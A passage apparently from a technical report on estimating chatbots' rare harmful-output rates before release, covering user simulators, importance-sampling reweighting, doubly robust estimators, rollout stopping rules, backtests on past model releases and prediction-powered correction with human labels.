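The ratio for each simulator is the variance in total words per user between conversations, divided by the same variance for real shoppers. A ratio of 1 means that simulated users varied as much as real ones.

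| How the researchers trained the simulator | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 or more turns (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label from the whole conversation (standard) | 1.76 | 3.52 | 7.19 (1.18 to 16.27) |
| The same, plus the agent's instructions | 1.28 | 1.35 | 2.14 (1.74 to 4.17) |
| State updated each turn | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.44 (0.52 to 5.65) |
| State updated each turn, plus the agent's instructions | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.07 (0.93 to 1.57) |

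The difference between 7.19 and 1.07 is large, but the two intervals overlap. Shoppers averaged only about 3.3 turns with these agents, so there were few long conversations to measure.

The ratio also combines errors in the average for each agent with errors in how much that agent's users vary. Real shoppers wrote about 40 words in total with each of the four agents. With standard training, the simulated average ranged from 28 words for the Domain Expert to 92 for the Efficient Matchmaker. When conversations from all four agents are pooled, these false differences between agents add variance, even if the simulated users of each agent vary by a realistic amount.

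A second experiment is closer to the theorem. The researchers trained classifiers to predict the label from a partial conversation and used them to estimate the variance of $\rho_{1:T}$ directly. Between two and five turns, the variance grew from 0.24 to 5.14 with standard training and from 0.02 to 0.05 with the combined remedy. Simulators built on the open model Qwen3 gave a similar result at five turns, with 3.81 for standard training and 0.11 for the combined remedy. But the researchers calculated the ratio for the turn-by-turn simulators relative to their changing states, and in theory that ratio is always 1. The low numbers therefore result partly from how they defined the measure.

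The averages are perhaps the most convincing evidence. Real shoppers wrote 11.7 words per turn to the Efficient Matchmaker, and 11.9% expressed negative feelings. With standard training, simulated shoppers wrote 25.4 words per turn, and 26.8% expressed negative feelings. With the combined remedy, the figures were 11.8 words and 12.2%.

Adding the agent's system prompt reduced the Matchmaker figure from 14.1 words per turn to 11.8, which the theory doesn't predict. A real shopper sees only the agent's replies, so a simulator that tracks the user's state turn by turn should gain nothing from the prompt. The prompt probably helped because the training data contained few agents this terse, and it gave the simulator more information for predicting how people would respond. If so, the experiment also shows the effect of sparse training data, which is separate from look-ahead bias.

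None of these results measure harm. Nobody in the footwear study asked for anything dangerous, and a simulator that gets the word count right can still be wrong about the one user in 10,000 who keeps arguing after a refusal.

On WildChat, where the proxy chatbot imitated the logged assistants and there was no deliberate policy change, the turn-by-turn simulator still missed several human frequencies:

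| | Real users | No label | Label from the whole conversation | State updated each turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of turns | 4.31 | 3.55 | 7.37 | 4.78 |
| Refined the request step by step | 48.4% | 32.3% | 28.7% | 30.2% |
| Wrote a highly detailed request | 11.5% | 11.3% | 24.5% | 21.1% |
| Accepted the result implicitly | 20.6% | 10.9% | 10.5% | 6.8% |
| Left the task unresolved | 85.4% | 91.1% | 83.2% | 76.8% |
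| Complained | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 4.3% |

Turn-by-turn states fixed most of the excess length caused by ordinary labels and brought complaints close to the human rate. But for the other four behaviours, the simulator with no label was closer to real users, so the results only partly support the paper's conclusion that these states resolve the labels' distortions. They also support leaving labels out when the aim is to estimate an overall rate, although the unlabelled simulator ends conversations too early and would miss some late failures.

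### When users bring different requests

All three remedies assume that the same people will make the same requests of any chatbot. But real users' expectations affect what they ask. Someone who got a useless answer last week may not ask again, and someone who hears that a new model can do the job may ask for the first time.

Suppose the old model is bad at finding security holes in software, so users ask for help with this in only one conversation in 10,000. If 1% of these conversations end in a harmful reply, they add one harmful conversation per million. If the new model is good at the task and users now ask for this help in one conversation in 1,000, they add ten per million at the same 1% failure rate. A simulator that reproduced the old users perfectly would still give an estimate of one per million, because its first messages, written before the new model has replied, would ask for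 this help at the old rate.

This is different from users reacting to the replies they get. In the footwear data, 51% of shoppers refined their request step by step with an agent called the Hesitant Assistant, compared with 8% with the Patient Guide, which offered two options at a time. A good simulator could learn such reactions from the conversation. The study could not have shown a change in what people ask for, because the researchers assigned the shopping tasks.

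OpenAI's comparison of prefixes from before and after the GPT-5.4 release would have detected some changes of this kind, and the shifts were small. But the two models were similar, and the later prefixes came from the second and third weeks after release. People may take months to discover what a model can do, and a new tool could change their requests much more than a routine update does. An evaluator can recalculate the rate using several assumed shares for a risky kind of request. In the example, plausible rates would range from one to ten per million, and more old data would not narrow that range.

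### Reweighting real conversations

There is also a way to estimate the new model's rate without any model of the user. The evaluator takes real conversations with the old model and gives more weight to those that the new model would have been more likely to produce. The weight for turn $t$ is

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid h_{t-1},u_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid h_{t-1},u_t)}$$

and the weight of the whole conversation, $w_{1:T}$, is the product over all turns. This is importance sampling applied to logged conversations, so the users' probabilities cancel. The weighted share of harmful conversations then estimates the new model's rate and is correct on average, as long as the old model had some chance of writing every reply the new one might write.

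For example, suppose the old model answers a question 20% of the time and refuses 80% of the time, while the new model answers 30% and refuses 70%. Each logged answer gets a weight of 1.5 and each refusal a weight of 0.875. In 1,000 logged conversations, the 200 answers then count as 300 and the 800 refusals as 700, which matches the new model's rates.

The trouble is that a few conversations can end up with nearly all the weight. Evaluators measure this with the effective sample size, which Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, write as

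$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2}$$

where $W_i$ is the weight of conversation $i$. If all the weights are equal, it is the number of conversations. If nine conversations have a weight of 0.1 and a tenth has a weight of 9.1, it is only 1.2.

In the refusal example, 1,000 conversations have an effective sample size of about 940 after one turn and 545 after ten, which is still useful. But the weights depend on the exact wording of each reply, not just on whether it was a refusal. Suppose that at every token the old model chooses between two words with equal probability, while the new model chooses them 55% and 45% of the time. Readers would hardly notice the difference. Yet after one reply of 300 tokens, the effective sample size is about a twentieth of the number of logged conversations. After ten such replies, an effective sample size of one requires about nine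 trillion logged conversations.

Researchers who train language models face the same problem when they reuse old samples. *VESPO* (2026) notes that the variance of a reply's weight grows exponentially with the reply's length, and that adjusting the weight for length introduces bias. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which weighting each token separately keeps the variance low but ignores changes in the probabilities of earlier tokens, while weighting the full sequence is unbiased but very noisy.

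### Weights that look healthy

Landesberg and Narayan tested reweighting as a way to rank five policies by answer quality, using single replies to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. One policy was a clone of the logging policy, so every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size should have been 100%. The effective sample size was 26%, because the recomputed probabilities of the logged replies were unreliable. For some other policies it was below 1%.

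They then smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample size above 80%. The weighted estimates still ranked pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, which is about chance. Generating fresh replies from each policy and grading those gave the correct ranking 94% of the time. The logs contained too few replies of the kind the new policies usually wrote, and smoothing could not add any. Replay also uses fresh replies to old prompts, so this result favours replay over reweighting for single replies.

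Weights that look uniform are even more likely to mislead when the harm is rare. Suppose the old model writes a certain harmful reply once in 100 million attempts and the new model once in 100,000. A million logged replies from the old model will contain no example 99% of the time, and the estimate will be zero. In the remaining 1%, one logged reply with a weight of 1,000 will give an estimate of about one in 1,000, a hundred times too high.

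Evaluators can reduce the variance by accepting some bias. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) does this with logs from a health-coaching chatbot. It describes each reply only by the tool and style the chatbot chose, treats every turn separately and caps the weights at 50. It does not claim to give an unbiased value for long conversations. These choices make sense for comparing coaching styles, but they would hide the rare harm in the last example. The cap would cut the weight of 1,000 to 50, and describing the reply only by tool and style would leave out the harmful wording.

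### Combining weights with a model

*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) combines the two approaches. A learned model predicts the outcome, and weighted real data correct its mistakes. This method already existed for single decisions, and the paper extends it to sequences.

Let $r_t$ be 1 if the reply at turn $t$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. Let $\hat Q_t$ be the model's prediction of how many harmful replies there will be from turn $t$ onwards, given the logged reply at that turn, and let $\hat V_t$ be the same prediction before the reply, averaged over what the new model might write. Starting from the end of a logged conversation, with $D_{T+1}=0$, the evaluator works backwards:

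$$D_t = \hat V_t + w_t\left(r_t + D_{t+1} - \hat Q_t\right)$$

The average of $D_1$ over all logged conversations estimates the number of harmful replies per conversation with the new model.

A single-turn example shows how the correction works. Suppose the old model gives direct advice 10% of the time and a referral 90% of the time, while the new model gives each half of the time. Direct advice is harmful in 4% of cases and a referral in 1%, so the new model's true rate is 2.5%. A learned model that wrongly predicts 3% for direct advice would estimate 2%. In the logs, direct advice has a weight of 5 and is harmful one percentage point more often than predicted. Direct advice makes up a tenth of the logs, so the correction is 0.1 × 5 × 1, or 0.5 points, which raises the estimate from 2% to 2.5%.

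The method is called doubly robust because, given enough data, its estimate is right if either the weights or the predictions are right. A good predictive model also reduces the noise, because the weights multiply only its small errors instead of the whole outcome. In one of Jiang and Li's tests, in which a simulated car had to climb a hill, the doubly robust method was more accurate than weighting alone. Landesberg and Narayan found no such benefit with language models. Their doubly robust estimates ordered 94.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 94.4% for fresh replies alone, because the weighted part added mostly noise.

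Jiang and Li also prove a limit on what any such method can do. When every history counts as a separate situation, as in a conversation, the variance of any unbiased estimate from one logged conversation is at least

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T+1}\mathbb{E}\left[w_{1:t-1}^2\,\operatorname{Var}_t(V_t)\right]$$

Here $V_t$ is the true expected number of harmful replies from turn $t$ onwards, and $\operatorname{Var}_t(V_t)$ measures how much that number varies with what the user writes next. At the last step, it measures any remaining randomness in the outcome. The squared weights are the ones that grew into the trillions in the token example. Even perfect predictions cannot remove this variance, because it comes from not knowing how users will respond. To do better from the same logs, an evaluator has to assume something about how users behave in similar situations, for example by using a learned user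 simulator, and accept the bias if the assumption is wrong.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, make a similar trade for software agents that browse websites or run code. Their learned model generates what the agent sees next, such as a web page, and they steer it towards pages that lead to actions the new agent is likely to take. They report that it ranks agents correctly on several benchmarks. But they steer using only the new agent's probabilities, without dividing by the old agent's, which they treat as unknown. With the full ratio, the steering would average to exactly 1 and have no effect, because a real site's next page doesn't depend on what the agent will click afterwards. Without the division, the simulated site favours pages on which the old and new agents would do the same thing. That could hide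 new failures, which are most likely where the two agents behave differently.

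## When should simulation be cut short or refused?

A simulated conversation should end once the simulator has too little data to predict what the user would write next. Researchers who train robots inside learned simulators cap the length of each rollout, stop it where several simulators disagree, or subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the reward. These rules were built for training, where a policy that avoids poorly understood situations usually loses only some performance. But an evaluator who excludes such situations when estimating a harmful-output rate may miss most of the harm.

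### Short rollouts from real conversations

In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), Janner, Fu and colleagues trained robots to run and hop using a learned model of how their bodies move. The model's long predictions drifted away from the real motion, so they started each rollout from a state the robot had actually been in and predicted only the next $k$ steps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as trusting a model only over short windows around states already visited.

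For a chatbot, the evaluator starts from a real prefix, and the new model and the simulator alternate until the simulator has written $k$ messages. Deployment simulation is the case $k=0$, where the new model writes one reply and the simulator writes nothing. With $k=3$, the new model writes four replies. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) uses a similar design to train an assistant. It keeps the real user's first message and simulates the later ones, up to a limit of five turns.

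A sensible fix in that work could also distort an estimated rate. The simulator sometimes repeated the user's previous message, so the software rejects repeats and samples again with more randomness. But some real users repeat a request after a refusal, and using this filter in an evaluation would remove those repeats.

A larger $k$ gives the simulator more chances to go wrong, while a smaller one leaves more of the conversation in the hands of the old model. Janner and colleagues prove a bound that contains both effects. Let $\epsilon_\pi$ be the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies' choices, and $\epsilon_m$ the model's error per step when the new policy is in control. Each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before it, so a rollout has an effective length of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. If no step can earn more than $r_{\max}$, the true total reward falls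 short of the estimate by at most

$$2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^{k}\,\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{k\,\epsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

As $k$ grows, the $\epsilon_\pi$ term shrinks and the $\epsilon_m$ term grows. Another simulated step lowers the bound only while $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$ is larger than $\epsilon_m$. With an effective length of ten turns ($\gamma=0.9$) and a policy change of 0.1, the best $k$ is 7 if the simulator's error is 0.05, 1 if it is 0.09, and 0 if it is 0.1 or more. By this measure, simulated users are useful only if the simulator's error is smaller than the difference between the two models.

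The formula can't usefully bound a rare rate. At $k=7$ it allows an error of about 17 harmful replies in a conversation that can contain at most ten. It also needs $\epsilon_m$, which nobody can measure until real users have talked to the new model. Janner and colleagues first assumed a worst case in which the error could rise by twice the policy change, but then the best $k$ was always 0. So they measured the increase instead, by training a model on data from one policy and testing it on later ones. The error grew as the policies moved apart, but more slowly when the model had more training data. An evaluator could do the same with two past releases by training a simulator on conversations with one chatbot and testing it on real conversations with its successor.

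In the robot experiments, one-step rollouts were hard to beat. On a hopping task, the best schedule gradually raised the rollout length $k$ from 1 to 15, while 200-step rollouts did worse and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. A robot trained on one-step rollouts also has a learned estimate of future reward, which takes the place of the missing steps. An evaluator counting harmful replies has no such substitute, so these results don't mean that one simulated message is enough.

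*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states that short branched rollouts resemble long real ones when the two policies are close and the model is close to reality, and that training on the very shortest rollouts gives a policy no incentive to account for later consequences. If a new chatbot draws users into dependence over six replies, rollouts with $k=3$ cannot show it. They measure the share of prefixes that lead to a harmful reply within four replies, and an evaluator should report the result that way, not as a rate per conversation.

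### Stopping where simulators disagree

A fixed $k$ gives every conversation the same rollout length, but a recipe request may stay predictable for ten turns, while a confession may be unpredictable from the first turn. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) instead estimates where a model is reliable and adjusts the length of each rollout to match.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) trains four models on the same data and compares their predictions at every step of a rollout. When the largest gap between two predictions exceeds a threshold, the rollout moves to a state called HALT, which it can never leave and which earns the lowest possible reward. A policy trained this way learns to avoid situations that the data do not cover.

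An evaluator can use the same stop but has to decide how to count the stopped conversations. Suppose that 20,000 of a million simulated conversations stop early because the simulators disagree, and that 98 of the other 980,000 contain a harmful reply. If 1% of the stopped conversations, or 200, would have become harmful had real users continued them, the true rate is 298 per million. Leaving out the stopped conversations gives an estimate of only 100 per million.

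| What the evaluator does with the 20,000 stopped rollouts | Estimate per million conversations |
|---|---|
| Discards them | 100 |
| Counts them as harmless | 98 |
| Counts them as harmful | 20,098 |

Discarding the stopped conversations makes the estimate three times too low, because the simulators disagree most about unusual conversations and, in this example, those are also the dangerous ones. If the stopped conversations were safer than average, discarding them would make the estimate too high. The evaluator can't tell from the completed rollouts whether the estimate is too low or too high.

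Discarding stopped conversations can also hide a difference between two models. Suppose only 5,000 in a million conversations with the old model are stopped, and the harm rates are the same as before, one in 10,000 for completed conversations and 1% for stopped ones. The old model's true rate is about 150 per million, half the new model's. Discarding the stopped conversations makes both rates appear to be 100 per million. A new model will often have more stopped conversations than the old one because the logs contain fewer conversations like its own.

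Counting every stopped rollout as harmful gives an upper bound instead. This follows the logic of HALT, which treats the unknown as the worst case. Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in their pessimistic simulation cannot exceed its true value, apart from errors in the starting situations and in the region that the models supposedly know. The same reasoning works for harm. Let $a$ be the share of rollouts with a harmful reply before any stop, $r$ the share that stop without one, and $\alpha$ the largest simulator error per message in the known region, in total variation distance. If the conversations start from real first messages and have at most $T$ user messages, then

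$$a - T\alpha \;\le\; p \;\le\; a + r + T\alpha$$

where $p$ is the true harmful-output rate per conversation. In the example, with $\alpha=0$, the true rate lies between 98 and 20,098 per million.

That upper bound is 67 times the true rate. To show that fewer than one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the evaluator would have to stop fewer than one rollout in 10,000. Errors within the known region also have to be very small, since an $\alpha$ of only 0.0001 per message adds another 1,000 per million over ten messages.

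Evidence from robots gives some support for the direction of the bound. When Kidambi and colleagues tracked policies during training, the value in the pessimistic simulation never substantially exceeded the real one. But their theorem requires a detector that can guarantee the model's accuracy, and their experiments instead use ensemble disagreement with a hand-tuned threshold, which provides no such guarantee.

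### Charging for uncertainty

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) lets the rollout continue but subtracts from the reward at every step a penalty proportional to $u$, an estimate of the model's error. A policy can then pass through a doubtful situation and return to familiar ones. The penalised reward is provably a lower bound on the true reward, provided that $u$ is never smaller than the actual error.

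For a harm rate, the evaluator adds the penalty instead of subtracting it:

$$p \;\le\; p_{\text{sim}} + c\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t\right]$$

Here $u_t$ is an upper bound on the total variation distance between real and simulated users' next messages, and $c$ is the most that any one message could change the probability of later harm. With $c=1$, an average $u_t$ of 0.001 over ten messages adds 10,000 per million to the simulated rate. If the evaluator knew that no message could change the probability by more than one percentage point, only 100 per million would be added. Yu and colleagues call the quantity that would give the exact correction elusive because it depends on the policy's true value. The same problem applies to $c$ for an untested chatbot.

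The practical $u$ has no guarantee either. It is the largest standard deviation that any model in the ensemble predicts for the next state, so it is high wherever the outcome is naturally variable. If applied to users, it would penalise natural variety in their messages as well as model uncertainty. The penalty should instead depend on whether several simulators predict different mixtures of messages.

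### How well disagreement tracks error

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared several measures of uncertainty with models' actual errors on two simulated robots. The standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions had rank correlations with the error of 0.82 and 0.79 in tests on data from other policies, and 0.61 and 0.79 in tests on policies that had learned to exploit the model's mistakes. The first kind of test is closer to an evaluator's situation, unless the developer also trained the chatbot on the same simulated users.

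Measures that compared the probabilities assigned to a complete next state did much worse, with correlations of 0.03 to 0.36 in the first test. Language models may have the same problem, because their most convenient measure of uncertainty is the probability of a message's exact words. Comparing the probabilities that each simulator assigns to the user asking again, leaving or complaining is probably safer.

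Even with a correlation of 0.8, confident predictions can be wrong. Lu and colleagues found that successful measures can assign high certainty to situations far from the training data. If the simulators make the same wrong prediction, the rollout continues, and any harm it misses appears in neither the harmful count nor the stopped share.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) uses the logged data to set the threshold for stopping a rollout. The method measures disagreement among an ensemble of 100 models at every logged step, then stops a rollout when its disagreement exceeds a chosen percentile of those values. It sets no fixed $k$ and uses one model from the ensemble throughout each rollout.

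The most lenient threshold, the highest disagreement in the logs, worked best on almost every dataset, and it let many rollouts run for 64 to 512 steps. Stopping at the 90th percentile instead reduced the average score on 12 robot-movement datasets from 80.1 to 22.5. This result challenges the usual preference for short rollouts, but mainly in training. Shorter rollouts did worse because they depended more on the learned estimate of future reward, which was far too optimistic. An evaluator who counts harmful replies uses no such estimate. The percentile method is easy to use in evaluation too, because it requires only old conversations.

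### Errors that all simulators share

Opinion surveys provide the most direct test of disagreement between simulated people. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) had six language models from four families answer 60 survey questions as randomly chosen residents of 12 countries, then compared their answers with those of real respondents. This gave 2,616 levels (the share of one country's people who chose a given option) and 14,388 contrasts between pairs of countries.

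Zerhoudi averaged the six models' estimates and called the average invalid if it was wrong by more than ten percentage points. A case stayed unresolved if the 95% confidence interval for the error included both acceptable and unacceptable values. Disagreement was the average distance of the six estimates from their mean, so calculating it required no human answers.

Disagreement predicted invalid contrasts better (AUC 0.87) than invalid levels (AUC 0.71). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen invalid estimate has more disagreement than a randomly chosen valid one, so 0.5 is chance. The difference between the two AUCs was 0.16 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.19).

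Shared errors help explain why levels are harder to estimate than contrasts. Suppose 40% of people in one country and 30% in another support a policy, but all six models estimate 55% and 45%. The models agree perfectly, yet both levels are 15 points too high. The ten-point contrast is still correct because the error cancels. In the survey data, all six models shared 58% of the error variance, which disagreement between models could not detect. About 65% of that shared part was the same in every country and cancelled in contrasts. Another part of it, 21% of the original variance, differed between countries, so it remained in the contrasts, where disagreement still could not detect it.

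Zerhoudi reduced the shared error with human answers from other countries, but that correction left the disagreement between models unchanged.

In a retrospective test, Zerhoudi referred the fifth of contrasts with the most disagreement to human assessment and left the rest to the simulators. The practical benefit was modest. Among contrasts with a clear verdict, 63.7% were invalid overall, compared with 54.8% of those left to the simulators. Of all the contrasts left to the simulators, 24% were valid, 25% invalid and 51% unresolved. Disagreement is a reasonable way to decide which contrasts people should check first, but these results don't justify skipping the check when the simulators agree.

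The AUC of 0.87 may also overstate how well the method works. When almost nobody picks an option in any country, the models can easily agree and be right, which makes valid cases easy to recognise. When Zerhoudi kept only the models' most popular option for each question, the AUC fell to 0.61 for contrasts and 0.35 for levels, so levels on which the models disagreed were now less likely to be invalid than those on which they agreed.

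The result about shared error probably transfers to chatbots, since simulated users tend to be too polite and forthcoming whichever assistant model plays them. An ensemble trained on resamples of one set of logs may share even more error than six separate models. Zerhoudi also studied dialogues in which one person tried to persuade another to donate money. Every simulator overstated engagement, so uniformly that these data could not test whether disagreement among simulators predicts error. The simulators again estimated contrasts more accurately than levels.

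The numbers do not transfer to rare harms. A margin of ten points is meaningless for a harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, because an estimate of zero would pass. Ratios are safer than differences for comparing two models on rare harms. If every simulator halves every rate, the difference between the models is also halved, but their ratio is still correct.

Neither comparison is reliable if the simulators' error depends on the chatbot. Zerhoudi cites a case from conversational search in which a prompted simulator overstated a system's effectiveness on the turns where real users found little. Such a bias would favor the worse system. In the earlier example with users in crisis, the ratio was wrong as well, because the two chatbots failed with different groups of users.

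### A rule for the evaluator

An evaluator could combine these methods into a procedure to follow before a release. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on a chatbot.

1. Test coverage. Let the new model answer a sample of real prefixes, and sort its replies by what users are likely to react to, such as a refusal, direct advice or a question. Then count the logged user reactions to each kind of reply in similar conversations. An effective sample size calculated from these kinds of reply, instead of their exact wording, summarises the result. If the new model often gives replies that only a handful of logged users have seen, refuse the multi-turn simulation and report the single-reply rate from replay.

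2. Choose $k$. Train the simulator on conversations with one past model and let it talk to that model's successor, starting from real prefixes. Compare the simulated users with the successor's real users after one message, two messages and so on. Common behaviours, such as leaving or asking again, provide enough data for this. Use the largest $k$ at which the rates still match within a tolerance chosen beforehand. If they don't match even after one message, use $k=0$.

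3. Set the stopping threshold on old data. Run the ensemble on old conversations that it did not see in training, over the same number of user messages as the planned rollouts, and record the highest disagreement in each. A threshold at the 99th percentile would stop 1% of ordinary old conversations, which already puts the upper bound near 10,000 per million. To test a limit of one in 10,000, the threshold has to stop fewer than one old conversation in 10,000, so the evaluator needs many more than 10,000 of them. Check that messages above the threshold really do have larger prediction errors, and fix the threshold before running the new model. Otherwise it is tempting to relax it until few rollouts stop.

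4. Report the refused share. In the example, the evaluator would report 98 harmful conversations, 20,000 stopped ones and 979,902 completed without harm, and so a rate between 98 and 20,098 per million if the simulator is right wherever its members agree. The old model's figures belong beside these, along with the topics on which rollouts stopped most often. If the refused share alone is above the acceptable rate of harm, the simulation cannot show that the model is safe enough, however few harmful replies it produced.

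## How can a simulated rate be checked against real data?

Before a model is released, an evaluator can check a simulator only against the known real harmful-output rates of earlier models. Once some people are using the new model, the evaluator can start to measure its rate directly, but rare harms show up only after a lot of use.

### Backtesting on past models

To run a backtest, the evaluator returns to a past release and forecasts it again, using only data from before that release. The simulator may learn from conversations with the model's predecessor, but not from conversations with the model itself. The evaluator then divides the real rate by the simulated one. If the real rate was twice the simulated rate, doubling the next model's simulated rate should correct it. With $m$ past releases, the correction is the geometric mean of their ratios:

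$$p_{\text{new}} \approx p_{\text{sim, new}} \times \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\frac{p_{\text{real},i}}{p_{\text{sim},i}}\right)^{1/m}$$

Williams and colleagues did not use this correction, but they published enough rates to try it on replayed prefixes. These are some of the ratios of real to forecast rates:

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
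| Hate | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 1.4 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Self-harm | 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.7 |

For harassment, the first two ratios have a geometric mean of 1.87. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 per 100,000 replies by 1.87 gives 68.3. The real rate was 63.4, so the adjustment reduces the error from 1.7x to 1.1x. For violent wrongdoing, the forecast of 15.9 was exactly right, but the same method multiplies it by 2.35 and gives 37.4.

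Across the nine categories with published rates for all three releases, the correction would have improved four GPT-5.4 forecasts, worsened five, and raised the typical error from 1.5x to 1.6x. Two past releases are evidently too few to correct most of these categories.

Part of the trouble is sampling error. If a ratio comes from $k_{\text{real}}$ real harmful replies and $k_{\text{sim}}$ simulated ones, its relative standard error is roughly

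$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{k_{\text{real}}}+\frac{1}{k_{\text{sim}}}}$$

The forecast self-harm rate for GPT-5.2 was 1.3 per 100,000, which means only two or three flagged replies in a simulation of 200,000, so the ratio of 3.8 could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The harassment ratios come from far more replies, but sampling error should still make them vary by around 15%. They vary by less than that, so their close agreement is partly luck.

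The correction also assumes that the simulator misses the same share of harm for the new model as it did before. That assumption failed in the earlier example with users in crisis, where the safer model looked more dangerous after every simulated rate was multiplied by seven.

A ratio also applies only to the version of the simulator that was backtested. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026) used simulated customers to study product and policy questions from twelve industry partners. One question compared two revisions of a client contract. When the simulated customers had detailed personas, acceptance was 17 percentage points higher for one revision than for the other. Without personas, it was about 16 points lower, though the prompts differed in other ways too. An evaluator has to run the backtests again after any change that could have such an effect.

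### Why past success cannot certify a new model

Even a long record of accurate backtests leaves a gap, which *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) describes. The three researchers, who work at Spotify, study when language models can replace the people in an A/B test, where a company randomly gives each person one of two versions of a product and compares the results.

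They borrow an idea from medicine, where a trial may measure a surrogate outcome, such as blood pressure, instead of waiting for strokes. Let $W$ be the version a person receives, $X$ the person's traits, $Y$ the real outcome and $Y^*$ the simulated one. $P$ marks whether the data come from the human study or the simulated one. The simulated outcomes can reveal the real effect if two conditions hold:

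$$\underbrace{Y \perp W \mid X, Y^*}_{\text{surrogacy}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{Y \perp P \mid X, Y^*}_{\text{comparability}}$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of". Surrogacy requires that, once we know a person's traits and simulated outcome, the version gives no further information about the real outcome. Comparability requires that simulated and real outcomes have the same relationship in both sets of data, and that the two sets cover similar cases. The evaluator can then learn that relationship from past human data and apply it to new simulated outcomes. Multiplying by a past ratio is a very simple version of this.

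Past data can disprove surrogacy. To test for it, the evaluator predicts real outcomes from simulated ones and checks whether the average error is zero for each past version. But passing this test does not establish surrogacy for a version that nobody has tried.

If the real rate was twice the simulated rate for each of five past chatbots, an evaluator might double the simulated rate for a sixth. A simulated rate of 10 harmful conversations per million would then give an estimate of 20. But if the sixth chatbot remembers earlier conversations and draws some users into dependence over several weeks, the simulation would miss this harm because each simulated user exists for only one conversation. If the dependence adds 60 harmful conversations per million, the true rate is 80. Checking five more past chatbots without memory would not have exposed the error.

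Persson and colleagues tried their method on the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of headline experiments from 2013 to 2015. They chose 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not. Question headlines reduced the share of people who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o mini's predicted click rates for the same headlines showed a reduction of 0.045 points, or 39% of the measured effect.

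The paper reports that flexible statistical corrections closed the gap, but the corrected effects were still only 62% and 68% of the real one, though the remaining difference was small enough to be chance. The corrections were also trained on other tests in the same archive, including tests of question headlines, so this experiment did not try them on a new kind of change. A simulation that did include a new kind of change gave unconvincing results, as the estimate missed the true effect by 19% for the new change and by 40% for the old one. The paper's logical argument doesn't depend on either experiment.

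Their analysis also identifies a problem with noisy simulations. If an evaluator fits a straight line from single simulated outcomes to real ones, random noise makes the corrected effect too small by a factor of

$$R_K = \frac{\text{signal variance}}{\text{signal variance} + \text{noise variance}/K}$$

where $K$ is the number of simulated outcomes averaged for each person. When signal and noise are equally large, one outcome per person recovers half of the effect and ten recover 91%.

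Surrogacy is more plausible if the simulator has learned from people's reactions to several versions of the chatbot and the new version resembles them. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) similarly argues that a model that reads heart recordings can stand in for a clinical outcome only if its training data contain the mechanism through which the treatment works. For chatbots, this favours simulators trained on logs from several models, but those logs don't help if the new version affects people through a mechanism that the logs don't contain.

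Simulations seem to reproduce the direction of an effect better than its size. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), language models consistently matched the direction of the main effects found in people, but the size of those effects varied widely between models. OpenAI's replayed conversations showed a similar pattern.

### Correcting a rate with a small real sample

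*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) distinguishes three strategies for validating simulated results, two of which matter here. One is to show that simulated people behaved realistically in a related study and then trust them in the new one, as in a backtest. The other is to collect some human data in the new study and use it to correct the simulation, which avoids assuming that past accuracy carries over.

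Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for the second approach. A machine makes predictions, $f$, for a large set of $N$ cases. People supply the correct answers, $y$, for a separate random sample of $n$ cases, for which the machine also makes predictions. The estimate is the machine's average minus its average error:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_j)-y_j\bigr), \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f-y)}{n}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N}}$$

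Suppose a grader marks 6% of 100,000 replies as harmful. People also label another 1,000 replies. The grader flags 60 of these, including 20 false alarms, and misses 5 harmful ones. It therefore overcounts by 15 replies, or 1.5 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 4.5%. The standard error is 0.50 percentage points, compared with 0.66 from the human labels alone. Getting the same precision without the grader would take about 1,700 human labels.

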